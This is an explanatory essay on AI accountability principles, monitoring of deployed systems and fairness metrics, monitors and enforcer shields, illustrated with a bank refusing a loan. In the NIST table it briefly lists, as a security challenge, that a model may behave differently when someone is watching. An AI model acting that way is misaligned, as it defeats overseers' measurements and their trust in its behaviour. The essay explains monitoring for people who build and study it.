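# AI accountability principles and the monitoring and control of deployed systems

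## What accountability principles require and what monitoring does

An artificial intelligence (AI) system uses the information it receives to produce a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort candidates, and the public uses them to answer questions and draft letters. Accountability principles state in general terms how the organisations behind these systems ought to behave and whom they must answer to. Monitoring means measuring a system in use so that somebody notices when it needs attention. Philosophers, lawyers and students of government supplied most of the ideas behind the principles, and software engineers built most of the monitors. An organisation that has signed up to the principles may well offer its monitoring as proof that it keeps them, but the strength of that proof depends on exactly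 what it promised and what it measures.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency

In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Earlier that year President Obama had called for a review of "big data". The review raised concerns that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally and that the people affected had no way to see how those decisions were made. In the workshop abstract, the organisers turned these concerns into questions for computer scientists. How can a program classify people accurately without discriminatory bias? Can a powerful model also be easy to interpret? Does it stay accurate once the public knows which inputs it uses? Are there practical ways to test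 an existing model for compliance with a policy? The last question concerns monitoring, but none of them concerns who has to answer to whom, although the workshop's title includes accountability.

The workshop grew into a conference, which first met in New York in February 2018 and took the name ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting. Researchers submitted a record 985 full papers to the ninth conference, in Montréal, up from 812 the year before, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

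Governments meanwhile wrote the same three words into official texts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its member countries revised in 2023 and 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It lists fairness alongside non-discrimination, equality, dignity and social justice, but gives no formula for it. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and eleven colleagues came closer to something an engineer could measure. They ask developers to ensure that decisions have no discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups, and they suggest calculating a system's error rates for each group separately. Numbers that compare how a system treats groups or similar individuals are called fairness metrics. There are several of these metrics, and they can contradict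 each other.

Transparency means making information about a system or a decision available to someone who can use it. The OECD wants organisations to explain in general what their systems can and cannot do, to tell people when they are dealing with one, and to give plain information, where feasible, about the data and factors behind an output. It also wants people harmed by an output to have enough information to challenge it, which is the hardest of these demands to meet. A bank could publish forty pages about its lending model without giving refused applicants the information they need to challenge its decisions.

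The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* makes those who develop, deploy or operate a system accountable for its proper functioning, each according to their role. They must also keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. The principle does not specify who makes these inquiries or what happens if the response is poor.

### Bovens's account and a refused loan

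The usual definition of accountability predates AI principles and comes from public administration. Mark Bovens, a professor of the subject at Utrecht, wanted to establish whether the European Union had the "accountability deficits" its critics alleged. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the sense people use to praise an official or organisation that behaves well. A company that calls itself accountable generally means the virtue, but outsiders can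 check whether it is accountable in the narrow sense.

Suppose a woman asks a bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank's model estimates from her records that she has an 88 per cent chance of repaying. The bank lends only when the estimate is above 90 per cent, so it e-mails her a refusal within a minute.

The actor here is the bank, although another firm built the model, a credit bureau supplied the records, and a manager who has since left chose the cut-off. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways round it. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or the person at the top, or any member, or each person for their own contribution. Only holding the organisation to account is practical for the applicant, since she can't find out who did what. Diakopoulos and colleagues also want the organisation to have a named role for someone responsible for fixing such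 problems promptly, and they rule out "The algorithm did it" as an excuse. The Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional society, likewise holds operators responsible for their decisions whether or not they used an algorithm to reach them (ACM, 2022).

The first forum is the woman herself. She asks for an explanation, and the bank tells her that the model gave heavy weight to three missed payments on a joint account. She replies that her former husband emptied the account after they separated, and asks whether any employee looked at that, or could have. The bank has now explained its decision and she has questioned it. She can also judge it, but her judgement has no consequences for the bank, so the process may go no further. For this reason, Bovens doubted whether accountability to clients and citizens was always full accountability. She therefore goes to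 an ombudsman, who decides that the bank should have considered her side and recommends a fresh decision.

In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose a penalty but can often obtain redress through publicity or through a parliament that can apply pressure. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly with such bodies in mind. He insists that consequences be possible, though they need not follow in every case. Without that possibility, an organization would merely be passing on information as it pleased.

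Transparency and control can both exist without accountability. If the bank publishes its refusal rates every year but no particular body examines them, there is transparency, which a forum needs, but no forum. If the head of lending dislikes the figures and orders the cut-off lowered to 85, that is control, meaning power over what the system does. The order may be a good one, but nobody has explained anything. Accountability is one form of control, on Bovens's account, and much control involves no accountability.

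The bank may also have to answer to several forums at once, each with its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court will decide whether the refusal was lawful, a banking regulator will assess whether the model is sound, and a newspaper will ask whether the refusal was scandalous. A record that satisfies the regulator may be no use to the applicant.

### Anomalies, breaches and wrongs

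Monitors and forums tend to look for different things, which can be divided into anomalies, breaches and wrongs. An anomaly is behaviour that is unusual for the system. A breach occurs when someone or something breaks a written rule, whether a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. A wrong occurs when a system or the organisation behind it treats someone as it should not. The three often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

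Every December, more people apply for small loans to buy presents. The applications stop resembling the lending model's training data, which sets off an alarm. The alarm has detected only an anomaly. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) mentions seasonal change as one of the harmless causes that engineers have to distinguish from faults in their own software.

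A breach can be neither unusual nor harmful. Suppose the bank's policy gives its clerks five working days to file a record of each large refusal, but they always take seven. The delay breaks the rule but is routine, and no applicant is worse off because the decisions are sound and the letters have already gone out.

The woman with the joint account may have been wronged without any change in the model's figures or breach of a rule. The model has counted missed payments on joint accounts the same way since the bank switched it on, so no figure has changed. If no law or policy forbids counting them, the bank has broken no rule either. If the ombudsman is right, the bank has still wronged her by holding another person's conduct against her. The bank could reply that she is responsible for a joint debt too. A person has to settle that disagreement, because it can't be settled by measurement.

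Anomalies are the easiest of the three to detect automatically, since a computer can compare this week's figures with last month's without any standard of right and wrong. But a monitor that detects only changes will miss unfairness that was there from the start, because that unfairness is part of the baseline.

### Six kinds of obligation

Some of the duties that follow from the principles apply before anything has gone wrong. One is to prevent harm, for which ACM wants developers to carry out extensive impact assessments before a system goes into use. Another is to keep records. In a 2017 statement, reprinted in American Scientist (2017), ACM asked for records of models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors could examine them if anyone suspected harm. By 2022 it wanted policymakers to make audit trails compulsory. The duty to explain applies as soon as somebody questions a decision.

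The remaining duties, to correct, compensate and report, apply once something has gone wrong. The OECD asks for ways to correct the system itself, by overriding, repairing or safely retiring it if it risks causing undue harm. Diakopoulos and colleagues also ask for a process by which people can correct errors in the data about them or in the decision. The duty to compensate, or more broadly to provide a remedy, concerns what an organisation does for the people it wronged, as distinct from repairing the system. Remediation is the last of six steps in the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which calls for it "when appropriate". The step before it, communicating what the organisation has done about the harm, is the duty to report. Reporting is now a legal duty for certain incidents (events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm).

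Monitoring can help with nearly all of this. It helps least with compensation, because an average over thousands of decisions does not identify the person the bank owes. To identify that person, the bank must have kept individual records and go back to them.

### How a monitor works, step by step

A monitor is a procedure that measures a system in use and reports when something needs attention. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes the basic design. Separate software copies the model's inputs and predictions, calculates figures from them, and compares those figures with what engineers expect. Monitoring can also be manual, with engineers inspecting the system from time to time or relying on user complaints, or it can combine automated and manual steps.

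Measurement is the first step in the detection and response loop, followed by alerting, deciding, acting and checking the effect. Suppose the bank handles 5,000 applications a week and normally refuses 30 per cent of them. Its engineers have set 36 per cent as the threshold for a response. One week the refusal rate reaches 41 per cent, and the software alerts an analyst. She finds that the firm supplying income data has begun sending monthly figures instead of yearly ones, so the model underestimates every applicant's income. A manager decides to suspend automatic refusals, staff take over the decisions, and engineers repair the data feed. The next week the refusal rate is 31 per cent, and the analyst closes the case.

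The monitoring loop worked by an engineer's standards, but the bank refused about 550 more people than usual in the bad week (11 per cent of 5,000), and those refusals still stand. The loop does not find these people or reconsider their applications unless somebody has built that in. It also never flagged the refusal of the woman with the joint account, because hers was among the 30 per cent of applications the bank ordinarily refuses.

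Such monitors are mostly meant to detect drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as with the December borrowers. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcome changes, for instance when a recession makes people with good records default. A fall in accuracy would be the surest sign of either, but measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which often come late or never. A borrower may take years to repay or default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Engineers therefore use an indicator, a quantity they can measure in place of the one they care about. Naveed and colleagues explain that shifts in the inputs and the predictions serve as indicators of accuracy.

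Computers are very good at measuring. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system for catching fraudulent messages that detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. The human steps are slower, and false alarms wear people out. If a team watches 40 independent indicators and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Widening the thresholds reduces false alarms, but the team then misses more faults.

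### From principle to threshold

To operationalise a principle is to turn it into requirements, measured quantities, thresholds and assigned tasks. For the bank the chain might run like this:

| Principle | Requirement | Indicator | Threshold | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Age must not count against applicants | Refusal rate of over-60s minus that of everyone else | More than 5 points for a month | Head of lending |
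| Transparency | Refused applicants learn the main reasons | Share of refusal letters with a reason in them | Below 99 per cent | Customer service manager |
| Accountability | The bank answers every complaint | Days until the reply | More than 30 | Complaints officer |

Each step from principle to indicator can lose part of what the principle requires. Older applicants may be worse or better risks on average, in which case equal refusal rates would be the wrong target. A letter can give a reason, such as "credit history", that explains nothing. The complaints officer can meet the deadline by sending a form letter on day 29, which satisfies the accountability indicator even though nobody has justified the decision.

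Some engineers write requirements as code, which leaves fewer steps between a requirement and its enforcement. In several of the designs that Nirujan and colleagues review, software checks each new version of a model against the coded rules and blocks its release if it fails or if evidence is missing. This is a control mechanism because it changes what the running system will do. It doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert, though a person still has to choose the rules and the numbers in them.

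Of the 136 works Naveed and colleagues collected, 45 list detecting falling performance as a goal and only eight list fairness. They left out studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so their counts describe the older kind of model that scores and classifies, which is the kind used to decide on loans.

### What NIST found in 2026

Until recently, the United States had no shared official vocabulary for monitoring deployed AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, began to develop one in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. "Post-deployment" means the period after a system is at least partly in operation. The paper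 covers only the system and whatever interacts with it directly, not wider matters such as economic trends.

This definition is broad and requires much less than Bovens's. Measurement counts as monitoring even if nobody responds to it and no outsider hears of it.

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. They report that 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium attended, which adds up to 216, but they also give a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers under six headings.

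| Category | Question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to compare against are scarce |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Few studies of how users and systems change each other |
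| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Fairness has no heading of its own. One participant asked whether some groups suffer more than their share of harmful events, and that question appears under large-scale impacts. A bank's duties under discrimination law would presumably go under compliance.

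Rao and colleagues list two open questions about responsibility: who should monitor, and who should remedy incidents. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The purpose of monitoring is also an open question. Participants wanted to know how it fits into the rest of risk management, and one asked how it differs from an audit. Others said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly, and that firms lack incentives to report incidents. One asked how anybody could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring, given how often compliance fails.

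These remarks are anonymous and come from notes, and NIST had mostly chosen the speakers for their interest in the subject. They show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is. Still, several federal agencies, model developers and outside evaluators took part, and if such specialists were still asking in 2025 who is supposed to act on an alarm, most organisations had probably not settled the question.

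### What happens in practice

Nirujan and colleagues review 44 studies of how engineers build principles such as fairness and accountability into working machine-learning systems. They find many mechanisms, including drift detectors, tamper-evident records of which data went into which model, and the coded release rules described above. But few of the studies follow a mechanism over a long period in a real production system, and few set out who is responsible for what when a human has to step in.

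The distance between proposals and everyday work has been called the aspiration–practice gap. The best evidence for it comes from two studies of publicly available code. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 projects whose developers were already using specialized tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even these developers mostly logged ordinary technical figures, such as training metrics and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups. Without such logs, nobody can later reconstruct how the system treated people. Zampetti and colleagues studied 53,925 projects and found that developers adopt lightweight tools for tracking experiments far more readily than tools that detect drift after release. The gap could be narrower in private code, such as a bank's, where a regulator may insist on records.

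A second problem, the policy-to-code gap, is that the principles use words like "fairness" without specifying what a developer should build, which quantity to watch or at what value to intervene. People in the same organisation interpret these words differently, and the rules they write go out of date when the law or the model changes. The review also supports the concern about false alarms, finding that teams that receive many alerts with little indication of what they mean lose trust in the monitor, and some ignore it or turn it off.

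In one of the 44 studies, Coombs and colleagues describe a feedback loop that does reach individual cases. In a registry of the American College of Radiology, a language model reads radiologists' reports, extracts the diagnosis, and compares it with an imaging system's prediction. When the two disagree, hospital staff can examine the case and feed the confirmed answer back. The language model can misread a report, so it also needs some monitoring.

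The two people who screened papers for the review agreed only weakly on which to include, with a kappa of 0.28 at the full-text stage (0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect). They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of reviewers might well have chosen a different 44 papers. The review's broad finding is more reliable than any of its counts, because Rao and colleagues heard much the same from practitioners.

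### Five questions to put to a case

Bovens asks four questions about any accountability arrangement: to whom the account is owed, who owes it, what it is about, and why it is owed. For a monitored AI system, the questions must also cover the machinery, and five are enough.

1. Which norm is at stake? For the refused applicant it is that a bank should not hold another person's conduct against her.
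2. What does the organisation measure? The bank measures its weekly refusal rate.
3. What triggers a response? A rate above 36 per cent does, and so might a complaint.
4. Who acts? An analyst investigates and a manager can suspend the model.
5. Who answers to whom? The analyst answers to the manager. The bank answers to the applicant only if she complains, and with any prospect of consequences only once the ombudsman takes up her case.

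## How a running system can be checked for fairness

An organisation that wants to monitor fairness first has to choose a measure. The philosopher Hedden counted eleven proposed measures in 2021, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Most of them compare groups of people, usually by race, sex or age. Moritz Hardt, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan explain why in *Relative notions of fairness*. Race and gender have shaped whole societies, so, unlike one employer's odd prejudice, they can limit a person's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once.

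### Four metrics and the ideas behind them

Suppose the bank's model flags the applicants it expects to default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. Demographic parity requires the bank to flag the same share of each group:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The bank's indicator for age, which compared refusal rates, was of this kind. New York City's impact ratios for hiring tools and Meta's variance measure for housing ads are similar. The moral idea is that a benefit such as credit should reach every group in proportion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) describes the metric as a good fit for hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Its weakness is that it ignores who would repay, so a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully among young applicants and picking old ones at random.

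Equal error rates take repayment into account. The model can flag someone who would have repaid (a false positive) or clear someone who goes on to default (a false negative), and both mistakes should be equally common in each group:

P(flagged | would repay, group A) = P(flagged | would repay, group B)

P(cleared | would default, group A) = P(cleared | would default, group B)

Researchers also call this equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that the bank approve the same share of people who would repay in each group. These metrics rest on the idea that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Babic and Johnson King. If the balance between the two kinds of mistake differs from group to group, they take that as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not care equally.

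Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, starts from the flag and asks how often it is right:

P(would default | flagged, group A) = P(would default | flagged, group B)

Under this metric, a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hedden defends a closely related metric that applies to every possible score and also requires the score to match the true rate. If a score of 70 meant a 70 per cent risk for men and a 50 per cent risk for women, anyone relying on it would treat people differently because of their sex. Hu replies that a score can mean the same thing for men and women but different things for other groups to which the same people belong. Only a perfectly accurate score would mean the same thing for all of these groups.

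Individual fairness drops the groups. It requires similar people to receive similar decisions, which Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, write as:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

Here x and x′ are two applicants' records, D(x) is the decision on the first, and d is a measure of distance. ε limits how far apart the records can be for the condition to apply, and δ limits how far apart the decisions may then be. The condition expresses the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but it doesn't define which cases are alike. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a missed payment on a joint account counts the same as one on an individual account.

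The maxim does not determine which group metric to use either, because people count as alike under equal error rates if they will behave alike, and under equal predictive value if they have the same score.

### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Officials use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, and both sets of figures were correct.

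Chouldechova showed that this was no coincidence. Call the share of a group that will default, or reoffend, the base rate, p. Let PPV be the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. For any group, they obey the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A lending model's false positive rate follows from the default rate (p), the model's false negative rate (FNR) and its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who default. In a group of N people, pN will default, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the model wrongly flags (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false positive rate.

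Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters the model misses | 20% | 20% |
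| Share of good payers it flags | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The model also fails demographic parity, since it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. If the engineers reduce group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent without missing more defaulters, the model flags 25 of that group's good payers instead of 100. The two groups then have equal false positive rates, but a flag is correct 94 per cent of the time in group A and only 80 per cent in group B.

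The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no errors, but neither is common. In the COMPAS records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, and with equal PPV and FNR for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

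A difference in false positive rates between groups matters once a label carries a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average gap between two groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the minimum is 12 months, the maximum is 36 months, and the false positive rates are 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, people in the first group who will not reoffend serve 3.6 months longer on average than their counterparts in the second.

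### What the choice of metric decides

An organisation that chooses a fairness metric is choosing which inequality to tolerate, and so who bears more of the mistakes. A lender has good reason to like equal predictive value, because it wants to know whether the people it turns away are bad risks, while an applicant who would have repaid cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers turned away. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

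The right choice also depends on what happens to the people the model flags. If a high-risk score led to job training rather than jail, Black defendants would have little reason to object to receiving too many high scores by mistake. Green and Hu reject the idea that a conflict between formulas is a conflict within fairness, calling it "mistaking the map for the territory".

Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it, because different base rates can produce such a difference even when the decision-maker weighs every mistake equally. A monitor's alarm should be treated in much the same way, as a reason to investigate, whichever metric triggers it.

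### Watching a sequence of decisions

The formulas above contain probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. A running system makes one decision after another, and its behaviour may change over time. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) models each decision as a coin toss, where heads is an approval and the coin's bias is the probability that the system approves. The bias may differ from toss to toss. To compare two groups, a monitor tracks one coin for each group and the gap between their biases.

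The framework separates three quantities. Outcome fairness is the share of heads so far, (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t. Bias fairness is the average of the underlying probabilities, (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t. Current fairness is the latest probability alone, pₜ. Suppose the bank's model approves older applicants with probability 0.8 for 900 decisions, and then an update cuts this to 0.5 for the next 100. Bias fairness is 0.77, and outcome fairness will be close to that, with some random variation. Current fairness is 0.5, which is the next older applicant's chance of approval, so checking only a long average can leave a recent change unnoticed for months.

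A monitor needs only a running count to measure the fairness of outcomes up to the present. It has to estimate probabilities, so for these it outputs an interval, such as 0.72 to 0.82, with a guarantee about how often such intervals miss the true value. There are two kinds of guarantee. A monitor is pointwise sound at 95 per cent if, at any given moment, its interval has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. It is uniformly sound at 95 per cent if there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval it outputs contains the true value.

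The uniform guarantee is much stronger than the pointwise one. A pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at some point. This matters little to an auditor who checks once, on a date fixed in advance. A monitor that may raise an alarm after any decision needs the uniform guarantee, because each check, like each extra indicator, adds another chance of a false alarm.

A monitor that sees only a system's decisions cannot determine its long-run approval rate. Cano and colleagues prove this with two systems, one that refuses every applicant and one that refuses the first k applicants and approves everyone after them. Their records are identical through the first k decisions, so until then a monitor must give the same answer for both. But the long-run approval rate is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second, so any interval narrow enough to be useful will be wrong for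 one of them. More data does not help, because k can always be larger than the number of decisions observed.

A monitor can predict a system's future behaviour only if its designers assume something about how the system changes. They may assume that the probability of a given outcome is fixed, that it moves among a limited set of states in a regular way, or that each outcome shifts it by a known amount. A wrong assumption can make the monitor's results badly misleading. For example, a system might switch very rarely between approving 90 per cent of applicants and approving 10 per cent, so that it approves half of them in the long run. After one long stretch at 90 per cent, a monitor built for a fixed probability would report with high confidence that the system was permanently biased.

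### How many decisions it takes

For a fixed probability, the pointwise monitor relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. After t decisions, with an error probability of δ, the margin on either side of the observed rate is:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

Suppose the bank has approved 300 of 400 younger applicants and 260 of 400 older ones, or 75 and 65 per cent. It wants 95 per cent confidence in the gap, so it allows each group an error probability of 2.5 per cent. The logarithm of 2/0.025 is about 4.38. Dividing by 800 and taking the square root gives a margin of 7.4 points for each group. Adding the two margins gives about 15 points, so the measured gap is 10 points, plus or minus about 15. The true gap could be as large as 25 points, or the bank could be slightly favouring older people.

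Narrowing the margin to ±10 points takes about 877 decisions in each group, and ±5 points takes about 3,500, because halving the margin requires four times the data. The uniform guarantee requires even more data for the same margin. At 400 decisions per group, Cano and colleagues' formula for it gives a margin of just over ±30 points on the gap.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative margin because it holds for any approval rate and any number of decisions. The usual textbook approximation would put the margin in this example at about ±6 points, but it becomes unreliable for small groups and also assumes that the probability stays fixed.

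These limits affect the thresholds that organisations set. The bank's rule for applicants over 60, for example, has a threshold of 5 points for a month. If one applicant in twenty is over 60, the bank sees 250 of them a week. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs between five and six weeks to know the gap to within 5 points, which is longer than the month in the rule. For a narrower group, such as women over 60 in one region, it might take a year, and the bank will probably have changed the model by then.

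### Enforcers that overwrite decisions

A monitor only reports, whereas an enforcer, or shield, is a control mechanism that sits between the system and the applicant and can change a decision before it takes effect. The simplest outcome enforcer in Cano and colleagues' framework approves the next person if the approval rate so far is at or below the target, and refuses them if it is above.

With a target of 70 per cent, the system approves the first applicant, which puts the approval rate at 100 per cent, so it refuses the second. It then approves the third and fourth, refuses the fifth, approves two more, refuses the eighth and approves the ninth and tenth. That makes seven approvals out of ten, and after t decisions the rate is always within 1/t of the target. The bank can run one copy of the system for each group and achieve almost perfect demographic parity.

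But the enforcer used no information from the applications, so the second, fifth and eighth applicants lost their loans because of their place in the queue. Deciding by position would be harmless for some uses. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) mentions a shield that alternates the advertisements of two companies that have paid the same amount. Neither company can object, since one slot is much like another. Loan applicants, however, differ in ways that matter to whether they should get a loan, and the target does not account for those differences.

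Other enforcers try to change the system's decisions as little as possible. One overrides decisions only when the chance of meeting the fairness target by a set deadline falls too low. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) attaches a penalty to each change. Its shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for reversing it. Engineers work out the shield's choices backwards from the deadline. A final tally that violates the fairness limit has an infinite penalty, one that satisfies it has none, and at each earlier step the shield takes the decision with the lowest expected total penalty. If the penalty reflects the model's confidence, the shield will mostly reverse borderline cases, so merit has some influence on which decisions change. In the paper's experiments, however, the penalties were constant, so the shield minimised the expected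 number of changes.

The shield was tested in simulations on four public datasets, covering incomes, criminal records, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. With the shield, they never broke it at the deadline, which came after 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. At a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9 per cent on average in every setting. Enforcing equal opportunity often reduced it far more, and on the German credit data the loss was above 50 per cent. A bank would probably stop using a model that lost this much accuracy, and its applicants might not want it to continue either.

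Meeting the limit in each period does not guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose a bank refuses all its applicants in January, one man and 99 women, and approves all its applicants in February, 99 men and one woman. Each month has perfect demographic parity, but over the two months the bank has approved 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women. Cano and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a shield that starts afresh each period can fail. A version that carries the history forward met the limit in every test run.

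The energy shields of 2026 intervene gradually instead of suddenly. When a decision would worsen an imbalance, the shield reverses it with a probability that grows with the imbalance. With one of the probability curves that Cano and colleagues tested, for a target of 50 per cent, the shield reverses 1 per cent of such decisions when the running rate is 55 per cent, 4 per cent at 60 and 25 per cent at 75. They prove that the rate will probably stay within a tolerated range in the short run and will settle at the target in the long run, provided engineers tune the curve to the system's own approval rate. If that approval rate keeps changing in unknown ways, no non-trivial shield can guarantee that the average settles at the target, although a steep enough curve still keeps it within a range.

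The shield has to intervene when the system's decisions are skewed away from the target. If a model approves 65 per cent of applicants and the target is 50, the shield ends up reversing 15 per cent of all decisions, which it selects partly at random. A woman whose approval was reversed could truthfully be told that the approval rate was high that week and that her application was selected partly by chance. An ombudsman would be unlikely to accept that as a justification.

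### Missing outcomes and missing groups

Some of these metrics require facts that the organisation doesn't have. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid a loan, but the standard loan example, which Cano and colleagues also use, assumes that it eventually does.

Suppose a bank's system approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 630 of them repay. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 refused applicants might have repaid, so the share of good payers turned away could be anything from 0 to 32 per cent (300 out of 930). If the figures for a second group are the same, the bank cannot tell whether it treats one group worse than the other by this measure. Waiting will not settle this, or show how many of the system's predictions of default were correct, because the applicants it refused received no loan to repay.

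A lender can measure demographic parity, which doesn't require outcomes, and the repayment rate among the people it approved. To learn whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay, it could lend to a small random sample of them and accept the losses. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for the equal opportunity shield, which needs the true outcome after each decision, including refusals, to make the next one.

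Group metrics also require the bank to know who belongs to which group. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive personal data. A bank that has never asked its customers about ethnicity may have protected their privacy, but it cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity. It could guess from surnames or postcodes, but wrong guesses will usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If the two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for one in five people in each, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6. A shield needs each person's group at the time of the decision, so the bank would be using ethnicity or age to decide individual cases, which discrimination law may forbid.

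Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection that collecting the labels does not answer. They argue that race and sex are partly made up of the social facts that go with them, such as which subjects a person was steered towards at school. If so, a column marked "male" or "female" records only part of what is meant to be compared.

### Tests of two monitors

Individual fairness avoids some of these difficulties because its formula contains neither groups nor outcomes. Gupta and colleagues built a monitor for it called Clemont. After each decision, Clemont lists all earlier people with similar records who received a different result. To do this, it has to store every record and result, while a group monitor needs only a few counts, but the list gives a reviewer particular cases to compare, which a gap in approval rates does not.

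The researchers ran the check on the decisions of existing models for German credit applicants, American incomes and the COMPAS defendants. With one set of ordinary models, the share of people whose decision conflicted with an earlier one was 0.0, 0.1 and 1.8 per cent. With another set it was 2.9, 23.2 and 55.4 per cent. They report that models trained to be fair generally did better, though violations often remained. The checks took around a millisecond per decision on a laptop, which is fast enough for a bank. The large difference between the two sets of models is harder to interpret, and is a reason not to judge a dataset or a task by a single violation rate.

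This definition has two limits. First, any cut-off will produce violations near it. If the bank requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, it will refuse an applicant at 89.9 per cent and accept one at 90.1, though the two are practically the same. Second, a monitor of this kind detects only inconsistency, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. If the bank refused everyone with a record like that of the woman with the joint account, Clemont would find no similar person who had been accepted.

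FairMon tries to make group metrics easy to write down and watch. A user enters a formula such as equalized odds almost as it appears in a textbook, and the program plots the rates as they change and marks each violation with a red bar. Baumeister and colleagues tested it first on the COMPAS records, replayed as if they were arriving live. Their rule raises an alarm when the share of reoffenders with a high score differs between groups by more than 10 percentage points, and the replay triggered it. The rule took 13 lines of code in the new notation, down from 30.

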